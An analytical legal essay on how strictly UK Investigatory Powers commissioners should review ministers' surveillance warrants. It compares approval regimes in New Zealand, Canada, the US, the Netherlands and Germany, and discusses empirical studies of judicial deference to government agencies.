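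This reasoning relies on commissioners to stop excessive warrants, which gives some indirect support to a strict reading of section 23. The support is limited because a commissioner using the Wednesbury test would also refuse the Birmingham warrant. The judges did not discuss a broad warrant that a sensible minister could defend, which would have better shown how much they expected of a commissioner.

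The statute tells the commissioner to review the minister's conclusions. In describing the rules for bulk personal datasets, the judges wrote that nobody may issue or approve a warrant unless both the minister and the commissioner "consider that it is necessary", which sounds as if each decides the question. But the judges were summarising the statute and were not settling whether the commissioner should review the minister's conclusions or decide afresh.

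In a later judgment on Liberty's claim, in 2022, the High Court applied European Union law that still had force in Britain after Brexit. Section 61 of the Act let an intelligence agency obtain communications data for some criminal investigations with the approval of one of its own senior officers. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, a bulletin by barristers, Liberty won on this point because the court held that the officer was not an independent body. 11KBW's *Divisional Court gives judgment on challenge to the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* reports that the judges found the other provisions compatible with EU law. As with the minister in Big Brother Watch, examining each request more closely would not have made up for the officer's lack of independence.

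Liberty appealed, and by then it could rely on the Grand Chamber's judgment. 5 Essex Chambers' *The adequacy of safeguards under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) notes that the government accepted that the judgment required some amendments to the Act. Computer Weekly reported Liberty's argument that state bodies did not always need a commissioner's approval before searching for journalists' confidential material. This complaint concerned when a commissioner becomes involved, and would have been the same however strictly he reviewed decisions.

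The Court of Appeal (2023) found most of the safeguards adequate. It ruled against the government on sharing bulk personal datasets with foreign authorities, because no statute, code or public policy contained the safeguards for it. It also sent back to the High Court one question about protection for journalists when the agencies hack in bulk. Neither the court's own summary nor 5 Essex Chambers' list of its conclusions mentions a ruling on how much commissioners may defer to ministers.

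Liberty therefore won on who approves and on whether the rules are public, but the litigation did little to settle the intensity of review under section 23. The most direct statement on that is still the one both sides agreed in 2019. The Supreme Court's 2025 rulings are more authoritative on proportionality in general, but they concerned sanctions and citizenship, so a court considering section 23 could distinguish them.

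### Does "verify" mean "decide afresh"?

An argument for a fresh decision could start from the ordinary meaning of "verify". To verify that a bridge is safe, an engineer has to find out whether it is safe, not just whether the builder had sensible reasons for thinking so. Likewise, a commissioner who finds only that the minister could reasonably have rejected a narrower warrant has not verified that the narrower warrant would fail.

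Zakharov provides some support for this. The Russian Constitutional Court had told judges to authorise an interception only if they were persuaded it was justified. The Strasbourg court treated this as, in substance, an instruction to verify reasonable suspicion and to require necessity and proportionality. That is very close to Starmer's "determine" test.

The secrecy of surveillance is another reason to require more than deferential review. In a passage quoted by Singh and Holgate, the Strasbourg court explained that someone who doesn't know about surveillance can't challenge it, so the procedure itself must protect that person's rights to an equivalent degree. In an open case, a court would eventually decide for itself whether the interference was proportionate. If the commissioner only asks whether the minister was reasonable, perhaps no one independent ever will. The Investigatory Powers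 Tribunal can decide the question if somebody complains, and it can also review the commissioners' own acts, but the agencies do not tell people that they have been under surveillance.

The case for review can start from the word "capable" in Zakharov, which requires the approver to have the power and the material to check a request. The Russian judges often had no evidence in front of them and applied no test of proportionality. Their failure was so complete that the court did not need to say how much weight an official's opinion may carry. Their approach was very different from that of a commissioner who reads the whole file, tests each claim against the evidence and then gives some weight to MI5's forecast.

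"Verification" also had a less demanding meaning in Big Brother Watch. The Grand Chamber wanted someone inside the agency to approve search terms linked to particular people, after a "separate and objective verification" of the analyst's justification. This verification checks the analyst's reasoning, and a colleague can carry it out. Similarly, an auditor verifying a company's accounts recalculates the totals but may accept the directors' estimate of a bad debt if the evidence supports it.

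Two further arguments for deference are weaker. The government could argue that the minister also has to verify necessity and proportionality, so the system as a whole meets the standard even if the commissioner defers. But Zakharov requires an authority independent of the executive to verify them, so the minister cannot do it for the commissioner. The government could also cite the "margin of appreciation", the freedom that the Strasbourg court leaves states in choosing how to protect national security. But that concerns how far an international court defers to a country, and it does not follow that a domestic judge should defer to a minister to the same extent.

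The commissioner must decide for himself whether facts support the suspicion and whether the measure is necessary and proportionate, as the argument for a fresh decision holds, so he cannot stop at the Wednesbury test. He may still give weight to expert opinion, as the argument for review holds, provided that he can see the basis for it. Nothing in Zakharov would justify him in refusing a proportionate warrant because he preferred another plan, so the case does not support full merits review. This standard is close to the one the commissioners adopted in 2018. However, the "very wide margin" they give ministers on national security would breach article 8 if it led them to accept a factual claim without checking it.

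This standard would make a difference in the case of the fourteen engineers. MI5 has facts that point to the four who opened the designs, but against the other ten it has only their membership of the group and the possibility that somebody borrowed a login. A commissioner applying Zakharov would look for reasonable grounds to suspect each of the ten, and would probably refuse to cover them on the current application.

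MI5 might reply that a thematic warrant covers a group, so it does not need separate grounds against each member. The High Court's 2019 judgment helps MI5's case. Chamberlain relied on Zakharov to attack thematic hacking warrants, but Singh and Holgate held that the Act and its code had sufficient safeguards, including a duty to name or describe as many of the people as is reasonably practicable. Bulk warrants are even further from individual suspicion. In its first judgment in Big Brother Watch, in 2018, the Strasbourg court said that requiring reasonable suspicion would make bulk interception impossible. For the broadest warrants, the commissioner therefore cannot test for reasonable suspicion, the part of the Zakharov test that is easiest to check against a file. He has to rely on necessity and proportionality, which depend more on the agencies' predictions.

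## What standard do other countries give the second approver?

Five other democracies require an independent approver to agree to some of their intelligence agencies' most intrusive surveillance, and each sets a different standard for that approver. In New Zealand, a commissioner decides jointly with the minister. A Canadian commissioner reviews whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable, while an American judge decides some questions for himself and largely accepts officials' word on others. The Dutch and German bodies decide only whether the surveillance is lawful, but the Dutch test is strict because Dutch law makes proportionality a condition of lawfulness.

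### New Zealand: a joint decision

New Zealand's intelligence agencies need a warrant to do anything that would otherwise be unlawful, such as intercepting phone calls or searching a house. *Fact sheet 6 authorisation framework* (2017), from the prime minister's department (DPMC), describes two types. The responsible minister and a Commissioner of Intelligence Warrants jointly issue Type 1 warrants, which concern New Zealand citizens and permanent residents. The minister alone issues Type 2 warrants, which concern everybody else. The commissioner is a former High Court judge, according to *Our methods*, a page from the domestic security service (NZSIS).

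The minister and the commissioner must each be satisfied that an application meets the Act's criteria for a warrant, which include necessity and proportionality. The commissioner does not review the minister's conclusions. IGIS's *Intelligence and Security Act 2017*, a guide from the Inspector-General who oversees the agencies, cites sections 57 and 58 for the requirement that both be satisfied. In law neither of them decides first, so the hardest question about section 23 of the British Act, how much weight to give the first decision-maker, barely arises here.

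John Reid worried in 2016 that a British judge's oversight might turn into "co-decision". New Zealand had openly chosen co-decision well before the 2017 Act. Under the previous law, according to GUARDINT's *The Law of the Five Eyes*, the minister and a retired judge signed domestic warrants together, and the agency had to give sworn evidence that the interception was necessary. The New Zealand judge Sir Bruce Robertson worked under that system, and his evidence left Lord Murphy thinking that judge and minister saw a warrant "with the same eyes".

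A joint decision also gives the commissioner more freedom on policy than his British counterpart has. He issues the warrant himself, so he has no obvious reason to sign one he considers a mistake. This freedom matters less because the most political warrants often don't reach him. Forsyth's example was a warrant against a foreign diplomat, which in New Zealand would be a Type 2 warrant for the minister alone. Section 63 of the *Intelligence and Security Act 2017* (New Zealand Legislation, 2017) also requires consultation with the Minister of Foreign Affairs for some warrants.

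If either the minister or the commissioner declines, there is no Type 1 warrant. The minister can't take the commissioner's refusal to a second commissioner, as a British minister can, because the minister and the commissioner don't review each other's decisions. The agency would have to change its application and try again.

There is little published evidence. RNZ (2018), the public broadcaster, reported that the agencies obtained 40 warrants in the Act's first nine months and that nobody declined an application. SecurityBrief's *GCSB welcomes Inspector-General's report on intelligence warrants* reports that 22 of the 40 were Type 1. So the approvers with the widest power to refuse apparently never used it in those nine months. But 22 warrants are too few to show much, and a commissioner may have had applications changed before he signed.

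The Inspector-General at the time, Cheryl Gwyn, did not consider any of the warrants irregular, but she questioned how the agencies interpreted the legal requirement for adequate detail. Her concerns included how the GCSB, the signals intelligence agency, applied for Type 1 warrants. Even a commissioner who makes his own decision depends on the information the agency gives him.

### Canada: reviewing the minister's reasons

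Canada gives its approver a role close to the one Theresa May described for British judges, who were to look for flaws in the decision rather than retake it. The Intelligence Commissioner, currently Simon Noël, examines authorizations for the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which collects signals intelligence, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). He must decide whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable, a test that the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner (2025) traces to section 14 of the Intelligence Commissioner Act. If he is satisfied that they are, he must approve the authorization, whatever he thinks of the operation.

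The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Standard of Review* (2024) describes a reasonable decision as "justified, transparent and intelligible". The minister's reasons must justify the decision in light of the facts and the law. The commissioner concentrates on those reasons and does not substitute his own reading of the facts or the law. He must not demand perfection or insist on the outcome he would have preferred. The office justifies this restraint as British ministers did in 2016, on the ground that whoever authorizes the activity should remain accountable for it.

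The minister therefore finds the facts, and the commissioner checks them against the application record. The commissioner reviews proportionality less directly. For foreign intelligence, the minister must conclude that the activities are reasonable and proportionate, and the commissioner decides whether that conclusion is reasonable.

On paper, the Canadian design is the most deferential of the five. But Canadian law requires the minister to write down conclusions that explain and justify the authorization. British law doesn't, as Joanna Cherry complained in 2016. If a Canadian minister hasn't explained why she rejected a narrower plan, the commissioner doesn't have to guess her reasons and can refuse approval on that ground.

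The commissioner must also give reasons, even when he approves. He normally has 30 days to decide, and a separate review agency receives a copy of every decision (Office of the Intelligence Commissioner, *Decisions*, 2025). He publishes redacted versions, so outsiders can see some of how he applies the test, which they can't do with a British commissioner's approvals.

In one published case, the Minister of National Defence authorized CSE to collect foreign intelligence in March 2023, after the head of CSE applied in writing and explained why the activities were necessary. Her authorization was not valid until the Intelligence Commissioner approved it (Office of the Intelligence Commissioner, 2023), and on 21 April he approved only part of it. When reviewing the next authorization a year later, the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner (2024) noted that only some of the activities could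 go ahead under the earlier one.

That year, the commissioner rejected one authorization outright and approved others only in part because the proposed activities were too broad, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's annual report. The breadth of the warrant for all fourteen engineers would also trouble a British commissioner. A reasonableness test can deal with excessive breadth if the minister's reasons support only some of the activities, because the commissioner can then strike out the rest. Under section 23, a British commissioner approves or refuses the minister's decision and has no express power to strike out part of it.

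A refusal binds the agencies, as Noël told MPs in a hearing recorded on openparliament.ca. Lux Ex Umbra (2025), a blog on Canadian signals intelligence, recounts that a civil liberties group took CSE to court in 2013, partly because no statute clearly allowed it to collect and use metadata relating to Canadians. Parliament later gave CSE a lawful way to do this, which requires a ministerial authorization and the commissioner's approval. If the commissioner refuses, CSE again lacks clear statutory authority. The minister can then issue a new authorization with a narrower scope or better reasons, or go to the Federal Court, which reviews federal decision-makers generally.

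Noël refused at least five of the 40 authorizations he reviewed from 2023 to 2025 in whole or in part, or one in eight. He made 13 decisions in 2023. In 2024 he reviewed another 13 and approved 11 in full, one with conditions and one in part, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2024 Annual Report tabled in Parliament*. In 2025 he reviewed 14, of which he approved 13 and partly approved one, according to Narcity's *Intelligence commissioner decisions hit new high*. British commissioners refused about one warrant in 650 in 2024, but the two rates are not comparable because a Canadian authorization can cover whole classes of activity for up to a year, which leaves far more room for something in it to go wrong.

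In 2024 Noël also attached a condition to an authorization for the first time, in a case concerning a foreign dataset. According to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner, he believed the CSIS director's conclusions would not have been reasonable without it. This stretches the idea of review a little, since an approver who adds a safeguard is helping to design the measure. It is still more restrained than a fresh decision because he may add only what the original decision needed to be reasonable.

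### The United States: two standards in one section

An American agency that wants to wiretap a suspected spy inside the country usually has to ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission. The court's federal judges hear only the government's side. The statute requires the judge to make separate findings and doesn't apply the same standard to all of them.

Suppose the FBI suspects that an American engineer is passing designs to a foreign government. The judge must find probable cause to believe that she is an agent of a foreign power. He makes this finding on the facts the applicant submits, as the text published by GovInfo requires, and owes no deference to the Attorney General, who has already approved the application. He may consider her past as well as her current activities. If he needs more information, he can demand it, a power the U.S. Congress included in the original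 1978 statute.

The judge also decides whether the FBI's rules for limiting what it collects, keeps and shares about Americans meet the statutory definition.

Other parts of the application rest on a certificate from a senior national security official, who must certify, among other things, that the FBI is looking for foreign intelligence and could not reasonably obtain it by normal investigative techniques. Because the engineer is a "United States person", a category that includes citizens and permanent residents, the judge checks that these certifications are "not clearly erroneous", in the words of the section as FindLaw reproduces it. In American law generally, a judge finds clear error only if he is firmly convinced that there has been a mistake, not merely because he would have answered differently.

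If the engineer were a foreign visitor, the judge would only confirm that the application contained the certifications, and would not examine them even for clear error.

American judges review most strictly whether the government has the right person, and much less strictly whether it needs to wiretap her. Since U3 and Shvidler, British courts have done roughly the reverse, deferring to the minister more on risk than on whether less intrusive means would be enough. The American approach has some justification, since judges assess probable cause every day in criminal cases and investigators know more than judges about which techniques are likely to work. But investigators also have an interest in the answer, and an American judge who suspects that a few weeks of ordinary detective work would have been enough usually has to let the certificate stand.

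The American test also doesn't require the judge to weigh the benefit of a particular wiretap against the intrusion. Under the statute, he "shall" issue the order if he makes the required findings, so he cannot refuse on the ground that the case seems too trivial or the operation unwise.

The judge can, however, issue the order "as modified", so a count of outright refusals would leave out whatever he cut. A refusal binds the agency, but the government can appeal to a special court of review and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The engineer can't appeal against an approval, because she doesn't know about it.

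### The Netherlands: a strict test of lawfulness

In the Netherlands, the interior minister gives the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) permission to use its most intrusive powers, and the defence minister does the same for the military service (MIVD). The permission then goes to the TIB, an independent board made up of two members with long experience as judges and one technical expert.

The board decides whether the minister gave permission lawfully, and its annual report for 2025 lists the five requirements it applies:

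- the service needs to use the power;
- the harm is not out of proportion to the aim;
- no lighter power would achieve the same result;
- the service uses the power in as targeted a way as possible;
- the request meets the formal requirements of the intelligence statute.

Most of this list falls under what British law calls necessity and proportionality. The Dutch statute makes these conditions of a lawful permission, so the board has to decide whether the surveillance is justified in order to decide whether the permission is lawful. The board may not refuse a lawful operation because it prefers another plan, but it does not have to accept the minister's view of proportionality. The interior ministry describes the board's judgment on these points as decisive.

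The TIB found 206 of the 4,615 requests it assessed in 2025 unlawful (4.5%). Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten* reports that the TIB found 159 of 4,445 unlawful in 2024 (3.6%). Proportionality was the most common problem in both years and played a part in more than half of the 2025 refusals.

Some of these refusals depended little on the standard of review. The board classed more than a quarter of the AIVD's and about 15% of the MIVD's as avoidable, because the service had left out information or forgotten a required element. It partly blamed the AIVD's decision to do less internal legal checking. A board applying the Wednesbury test would also have refused many of these requests.

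The board also publishes what happened after a refusal, which British commissioners do not. In almost 70% of these cases, the board later approved a revised request from the service. Some revisions made the surveillance more targeted, so the refusal reduced the intrusion as well as improving the paperwork, but the report doesn't give the number of such revisions. The remaining 60 requests, which the services dropped or the board refused more than once, were 1.3% of all requests, or roughly one a week.

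Some of the 60 were disagreements of principle. The services often wanted to use their powers against what the board calls "non-targets", people or companies who pose no threat but may have information about someone who does. The board accepts this in some circumstances, but not on the scale the services would like. The ten engineers who never opened the drone designs resemble non-targets, and the Dutch board would probably want a stronger reason for listening to them than the possibility that someone borrowed a login.

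The board also tests predictions. Dutch permissions usually last three months, so a long operation returns to the board repeatedly for renewal. When the services ask to renew their interception of internet cables, which collects data on many people who are not under investigation, the board compares what the method has produced with how much data it has collected. In both 2024 and 2025 it thought the results were lagging behind the services' high expectations. The board can check results against the earlier predictions without making a forecast of its own.

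The board's technical knowledge helps it find gaps in a file. In one hacking case, the MIVD had not described the specific technical risks. The board already knew that such risks existed, and it refused because neither it nor the minister could judge proportionality without a description of them. A judge who had only the application to go on might not have noticed the omission.

### The Dutch add an appeal

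A refusal by the TIB cancels the minister's permission automatically. Until July 2024 the minister could not appeal, and for most operations she still can't. An official evaluation of the 2017 statute described the lack of an appeal as a design flaw, according to the interior minister's letter to parliament (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). If the TIB and the services disagreed about what the law meant, no court could settle it. The minister's example was whether someone involved in organised crime still counts as a danger to national security.

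This is a serious objection to giving a strict approver the last word. A strict approver who misreads the law can block a whole category of sound operations, while a deferential one who makes the same mistake still lets many through. The objection supports allowing an appeal, but it doesn't settle how closely the board should review operations.

A temporary statute, in force since 1 July 2024, introduced an appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, chiefly Russia and China. For certain powers, it also replaced part of the TIB's advance review with binding supervision by the CTIVD, the other Dutch oversight body, while the operation runs.

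The only appeal so far ended in May 2025, and the defence minister won. The TIB had misunderstood how far the permission extended and how the service would reduce the data it collected. The clarified facts did not support the board's conclusions on proportionality and targeting, so the court annulled the decision and told the board to decide again. The court corrected the board's mistake without having to tell it to trust the minister's judgment more. Such mistakes are easy to make when deciding on a written file.

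The appeal has given the board more work. The board used to explain only why it was refusing, but it now writes out all its reasoning in case a court examines it, and an appeal takes up much of its 17 staff's time. In AIVD and MIVD's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), an early assessment of the temporary statute, ministers welcomed the appeal but complained that a few decisions had taken more than four weeks, and suggested a statutory deadline. They also reported that the services had not yet used automated analysis on data from bulk interception, because the services and the two oversight bodies disagreed about how to apply the rules.

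The government wants to finish a full revision of the intelligence statute by 1 July 2028, when the temporary statute expires. It plans to allow appeals against all of the board's decisions. Both oversight bodies expect to become part of a single regulator. In December 2025 the interior minister accepted that the services needed the wider right of appeal but declined to introduce it early, because a separate bill would delay the main one.

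### Germany: legality with a constitutional background

Germany's system comes from a May 2020 Constitutional Court ruling on the foreign intelligence service, the BND. The court required two kinds of independent control (Omnilex, 2020). A court-like body with power to make final decisions had to review the main steps of strategic surveillance, which collects foreign communications in bulk. An administrative body had to check samples from the whole process on its own initiative. The government's bill repeated the court's reasoning that these powers are proportionate only if independent legal review accompanies them (Bundesregierung, 2020).

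The result was the Independent Control Council. According to *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf*, a paper from the Berlin think tank interface, the council reviews the legality of the BND's strategic surveillance and of its hacking of foreigners abroad, but none of the BND's other work. If the council finds an order unlawful, its decision binds the BND.

German constitutional law requires any state interference with a basic right to be proportionate, so a disproportionate order is unlawful. The Council, like the Dutch board, therefore has to consider proportionality when it reviews legality. It works in secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much weight it gives to the BND's own predictions.

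One reason to defer is that an elected minister made the decision. That reason is weaker in Germany than in Britain, because the president of the BND, an agency head, signs the orders for hacking operations abroad that the Council reviews.

A German case shows a risk in giving one body the last word on legality. The federal data protection commissioner wanted to see the hacking orders behind a BND data file. The BND refused, arguing that only the Council could review whether those orders were lawful, according to the judgment of 4 March 2026 on Omnilex (2026). The Federal Administrative Court held that the commissioner could not sue for access. heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information* reports that the judges did not decide how responsibilities are divided between the Council and the commissioner. It is not clear who else could notice if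 the Council approved an unlawful order.

These rules may soon change. In July, Schantz (2026) assessed a 707-page government draft that would completely overhaul the law on the BND. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, he complained that the government had allowed too little time for comment.

### One statute, several standards

The American statute shows that a legislature can set a separate standard for each finding, whereas the British debate of 2016 treated the standard as a single choice about how much weight to give the minister or the judge. New Zealand varies the judge's role by target, giving the judge an equal vote when the target is a New Zealander and no vote otherwise. Under the Dutch temporary statute, one body checks some things before an operation and another checks other things while it is under way. Anderson's scheme for the 2016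 Act would also have varied the judge's role, with judges alone approving police warrants.

If the approver defers on some questions but not others, someone has to decide which kind of question each disagreement raises, and officials have a reason to describe a doubtful point as one on which the approver must defer. The American statute limits this by naming the certifications that get lighter review. Fulford's "very wide margin" for national security aims is less clearly defined.

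The name of a test is also a poor guide to its strictness. A Dutch reviewer of "lawfulness" can refuse a disproportionate operation even if the minister's view was reasonable, because the statute makes proportionality a condition of a lawful permission. The Human Rights Act has a similar effect in Britain. But section 23 lacks the Dutch list, which leaves no doubt about the questions the reviewer has to ask.

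A deferential test can also constrain the minister to some extent if the law requires her to give reasons. Canada's commissioner may not substitute his own view, yet he regularly narrows authorizations, and the reasons he receives probably help him do so. Reasons give the approver something definite to test and would help under any of the five designs, although a skilled official can write a persuasive justification for a bad plan.

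| Country | What the approver decides | Who finds the facts | Can the approver refuse on policy grounds? | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand (citizens and permanent residents) | Whether to issue the warrant, jointly with the minister | Minister and commissioner, each from the agency's application | Probably | No warrant; the agency can apply again |
| Canada | Whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable | Minister; the commissioner checks her reasons against the record | No | The refused activities cannot go ahead; new authorization or Federal Court review |
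| United States | Probable cause for himself; certifications about US persons only for clear error | Judge, from the facts the government submits | No | No order; the government can appeal |
| Netherlands | Whether the permission is lawful, including necessity and proportionality | Board, from the request, its own questions and its technical knowledge | No | Permission lapses; appeal only under the temporary statute |
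| Germany | Whether the order is legal, including proportionality | Council, from the BND's orders and files | No | The order cannot stand; the Council's decision is final |

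## Does a stricter standard stop more unsound decisions?

Nobody has directly tested whether stricter review of warrants stops more unsound decisions. The best evidence comes from American courts, which review thousands of government agency decisions under different standards. Agencies lose far more often when judges announce a strict standard. But when the Supreme Court made the law more deferential in the twentieth century, agencies' success rate barely changed, and the evidence about its return to a stricter rule in 2024 is still mixed. The studies also counted how often agencies won, not whether the decisions that judges stopped were unsound. The case for a stricter commissioner therefore rests partly on guesses about how many errors each standard would catch and how much harm each error would do.

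### Agency win rates under different standards

Most of the American research concerns what statutes mean. For example, Congress might tell the environmental agency to regulate each "source" of pollution, and the agency might decide that a whole factory counts as one source. From 1984 to 2024, under a rule called Chevron deference, a court generally had to accept such a reading if the statute was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. Under a weaker rule, Skidmore deference, the agency's reading gets only as much weight as its reasoning and consistency deserve. On de novo review, the nearest American counterpart to merits review, the judge decides the meaning independently.

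Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, examined 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes, reviewed in 1,327 published federal appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited Chevron. They recorded which standard the court applied to each interpretation and whether the agency won.

| Standard the court applied | Readings reviewed | Agency won |
|---|---|---|
| Chevron deference | 1,166 | 77.4% |
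| Court did not choose a standard | 107 | 66.4% |
| Skidmore deference | 168 | 56.0% |
| De novo review | 117 | 38.5% |

Agencies were twice as likely to win under Chevron deference as under de novo review, where the court decides afresh. If the standard alone caused that difference, replacing deference with de novo review would nearly triple the agencies' losses.

David Zaring, a law professor, had already reached the opposite conclusion in *Rule by Reasonableness* (2011). He pooled eleven studies of different standards, with 5,081 observations. Courts upheld the agencies 69% of the time, and the rate varied little from study to study (standard deviation about 7.5 percentage points). His own contribution covered 226 cases about agencies' findings of fact. Courts upheld about 70% of the findings under either of the two tests they used, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews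 legal scholarship. Zaring thinks that judges mostly ask whether the agency acted reasonably, whatever test they name. He quotes a federal appeals court that said its answer would be the same under de novo review, Skidmore or Chevron.

A pooled average can hide a large effect if few of the cases involve the strictest standard. Richard Pierce, another law professor, also compared the earlier studies and concluded that the choice of doctrine mattered little. But Barnett and Walker point out that only one of those studies had a figure for de novo review, and that figure came from the Supreme Court. Agencies there won 66.0% of cases on de novo review and 76.2% under Chevron, a much smaller gap than in the appeals courts. Barnett and Walker suggest that deference may constrain ordinary appeals judges more than it constrains the justices. A commissioner is more like an appeals judge, since he handles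 a steady flow of cases and a higher court can tell him what his test means.

### When judges choose the standard

The gap in the appeals courts may still exaggerate the effect of the standard, because judges have some freedom to choose which standard they apply. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz, 2026) gives the extreme example of judges who cite Chevron only after deciding that the agency should win. Agencies would then win every Chevron case, even if the doctrine had never changed a judge's mind.

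Barnett and Walker's figures show how this could happen within Chevron. A judge first asks whether the statute is clear, and defers only if it is not. Agencies won 39.0% of the disputes that judges settled by finding the statute clear, almost exactly their success rate on de novo review. When judges went on to the deferential step, agencies won 93.8%. An agency that contradicts a clear statute ought to lose, so the gap doesn't prove that judges manipulate the test. But the figures would look the same if some judges found a statute clear because they disliked the agency's reading. A commissioner has a similar choice when he decides whether a doubtful point in a warrant is about national security, on which he gives the minister a wide margin, or about less intrusive means.

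Stiglitz avoided part of this problem by comparing whole periods, regardless of the standard the judges cited. His data were about 490,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the appeals courts since 1875. A language model picked out roughly 28,000 in which an agency's reading of a statute was at issue. Law students classified several hundred cases by hand, and Stiglitz used their answers to train a second model to tell whether the agency had won. He then compared results before and after 1937, when courts began to defer more, and before and after Chevron in 1984. Some of his comparisons followed the same judges across the change, so new appointments could not explain the result.

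Agencies won about 60% of their cases in the appeals courts in all three periods. In all but one of his estimates for those courts, Stiglitz could rule out a change of five percentage points or more from the introduction of Chevron. His results for the Supreme Court were less clear, partly because the justices choose which cases to hear.

A steady win rate doesn't show that the standard is irrelevant, because agencies can adjust their decisions to it. In Stiglitz's model, an agency picks a reading of the law on a scale from 0 (cautious) to 1 (bold), and each judge has a limit beyond which he rejects it. The agency prefers bolder readings but gets nothing if it loses. If the judges' limits are spread evenly along the scale, the agency does best by choosing 0.5, and it wins half its cases. If deference then raises every judge's limit by 0.2, the agency would win 70% of the time with its old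 reading, but it does better by moving to 0.6 and winning 60%. The win rate rises by 10 points instead of 20 because the agency has chosen a bolder reading.

Stiglitz accepts that he can't rule out this explanation. He doubts it accounts for his results, because the changes were small even in the first few years, before agencies had much time to adapt, and some agencies did worse after deference increased.

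His simpler explanation is that judges are generalists with little time and a few young assistants, so they side with the agency in most cases under any standard. In the few cases they care about, they can usually find a respectable way to reject the agency's view. If he is right, the number of commissioners and the help they get may matter more than the wording of section 23. He suggests testing the idea against two sudden increases in the capacity of the American appeals courts. In 1930 Congress first gave each of their judges a law clerk, and in 1978 it increased the number of judgeships by about a third.

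### Since the end of Chevron

In June 2024 the Supreme Court abolished *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute for themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's experience, as under *Skidmore*. If the best reading is that Congress left a choice to the agency, they check only that the agency chose reasonably and stayed within its limits.

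Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 cases from the first 14 months for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. Agencies won 52 of them, or 57%, compared with more than 70% in studies of Chevron. The results depended heavily on how the court described the statute:

- In 19 cases the court found the statute clear, and agencies won four.
- In 18 cases it held that Congress had left the agency some discretion, and agencies won 16.
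- In 49 cases it settled the meaning for itself, and agencies won 27.
- In the other five an earlier ruling already protected the agency's reading, and the agency won.

In 15 of the 49 cases where judges interpreted the law for themselves, they used some element of Skidmore, giving weight to the agency's view. Agencies won eight of the 15, so this made no visible difference, although 15 cases is a very small sample.

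The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a rival advocacy group, welcomed the lower win rate. It argues in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that the Supreme Court's decision was supposed to produce this fall, because judges are again deciding what the law means.

The win rate may not have fallen much. Barnett and Walker's overall figure of 71% came only from decisions that cited Chevron. Stiglitz included decisions regardless of what they cited and found a rate of about 60% for the appeals courts in the Chevron years, which is close to 57%. The 57% is based on only 91 cases, so chance alone could move it by about ten points in either direction.

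Other early reports conflict. Craig (2025), in the Minnesota Law Review, found that the lower federal courts struck down almost 84% of the new agency rules they reviewed, but treated agencies' orders and other actions quite differently. Many of those rules would have been vulnerable under the old law too. Lawyers at the Justice Department, which defends the agencies in court, see less change. Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* quotes one of them, Lindsay Clayton, telling a panel that win rates were "pretty consistent" so far. Lucero (2026), in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, reports a similar assessment from a department lawyer in January 2026. The department's count may still be accurate, although it has an interest in telling people that agencies still win.

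### What open litigation can tell us about secret warrants

The American disputes are mainly about law, and a commissioner already owes the minister no deference on questions of law. The commissioner's difficult cases depend on facts, predictions and the final balance. Zaring's 226 cases about findings of fact are closer to that work, and the choice of test made almost no difference in them. But both tests are fairly deferential, so Zaring's result doesn't show what would happen if judges found the facts for themselves.

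Cases also reach the two kinds of judge differently. An American court reviews an agency's decision because somebody thinks it is wrong and will pay lawyers to challenge it, and people often don't sue when they expect the court to defer. A commissioner reviews every request, including the many sound ones, so merits review is unlikely to raise the British refusal rate from one in 650 to anything near the rate at which American agencies lose in court.

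The largest difference is probably that nobody argues the other side. As Stiglitz notes, judges who have no specialist knowledge and can't investigate for themselves rely on the parties to produce the relevant information. In the case of the fourteen engineers, a lawyer for the ten who never opened the drone designs would ask how often MI5 has seen anyone borrow a colleague's login. Without that lawyer, a judge who is free to disagree with MI5 may not find a reason to. The American figures may therefore overstate how much a strict standard would achieve in secret proceedings, but nobody has measured by how much.

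Timing, however, may make it easier for a commissioner to refuse a warrant than for an American judge to rule against an agency. The judge may undo a rule that took years to write, whereas the commissioner usually sends the officials back to improve the warrant.

### A thousand requests

This example, with invented numbers, shows what the argument depends on. Suppose officials send a minister 1,000 requests, of which 100 are unsound, meaning that someone who knew all the facts would find them unnecessary or disproportionate. The minister stops 60 of the unsound requests and approves all 900 sound ones. A reviewer then receives 940 requests, of which 40 are unsound.

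| | Deferential reviewer | Merits reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound requests stopped | 10 | 28 |
| Unsound requests approved | 30 | 12 |
| Sound requests refused | 9 | 36 |

Merits review stops 18 more unsound requests than judicial review, but it refuses 27 more sound ones. It is therefore better only if a wrong approval does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong refusal (27/18 = 1.5).

The merits reviewer refuses 64 requests, 36 of them mistakenly, so he is wrong more often than right when he overrules the minister. Merits review could still be the better standard, because approving the 18 extra unsound requests it stops might do far more harm than refusing the 27 extra sound ones.

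A wrong refusal often causes only some delay and paperwork. The Dutch services, for example, usually won approval later with a revised request. But if an attack happens during the delay, the harm is enormous. A wrong approval lets officials read the private messages of people they had no good reason to watch, and destroying the copies later doesn't undo that. In a slow investigation like that of the fourteen engineers, it seems reasonable to treat a wrong approval as more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The multiple could be much higher for an AI tasking whose effects nobody can reverse.

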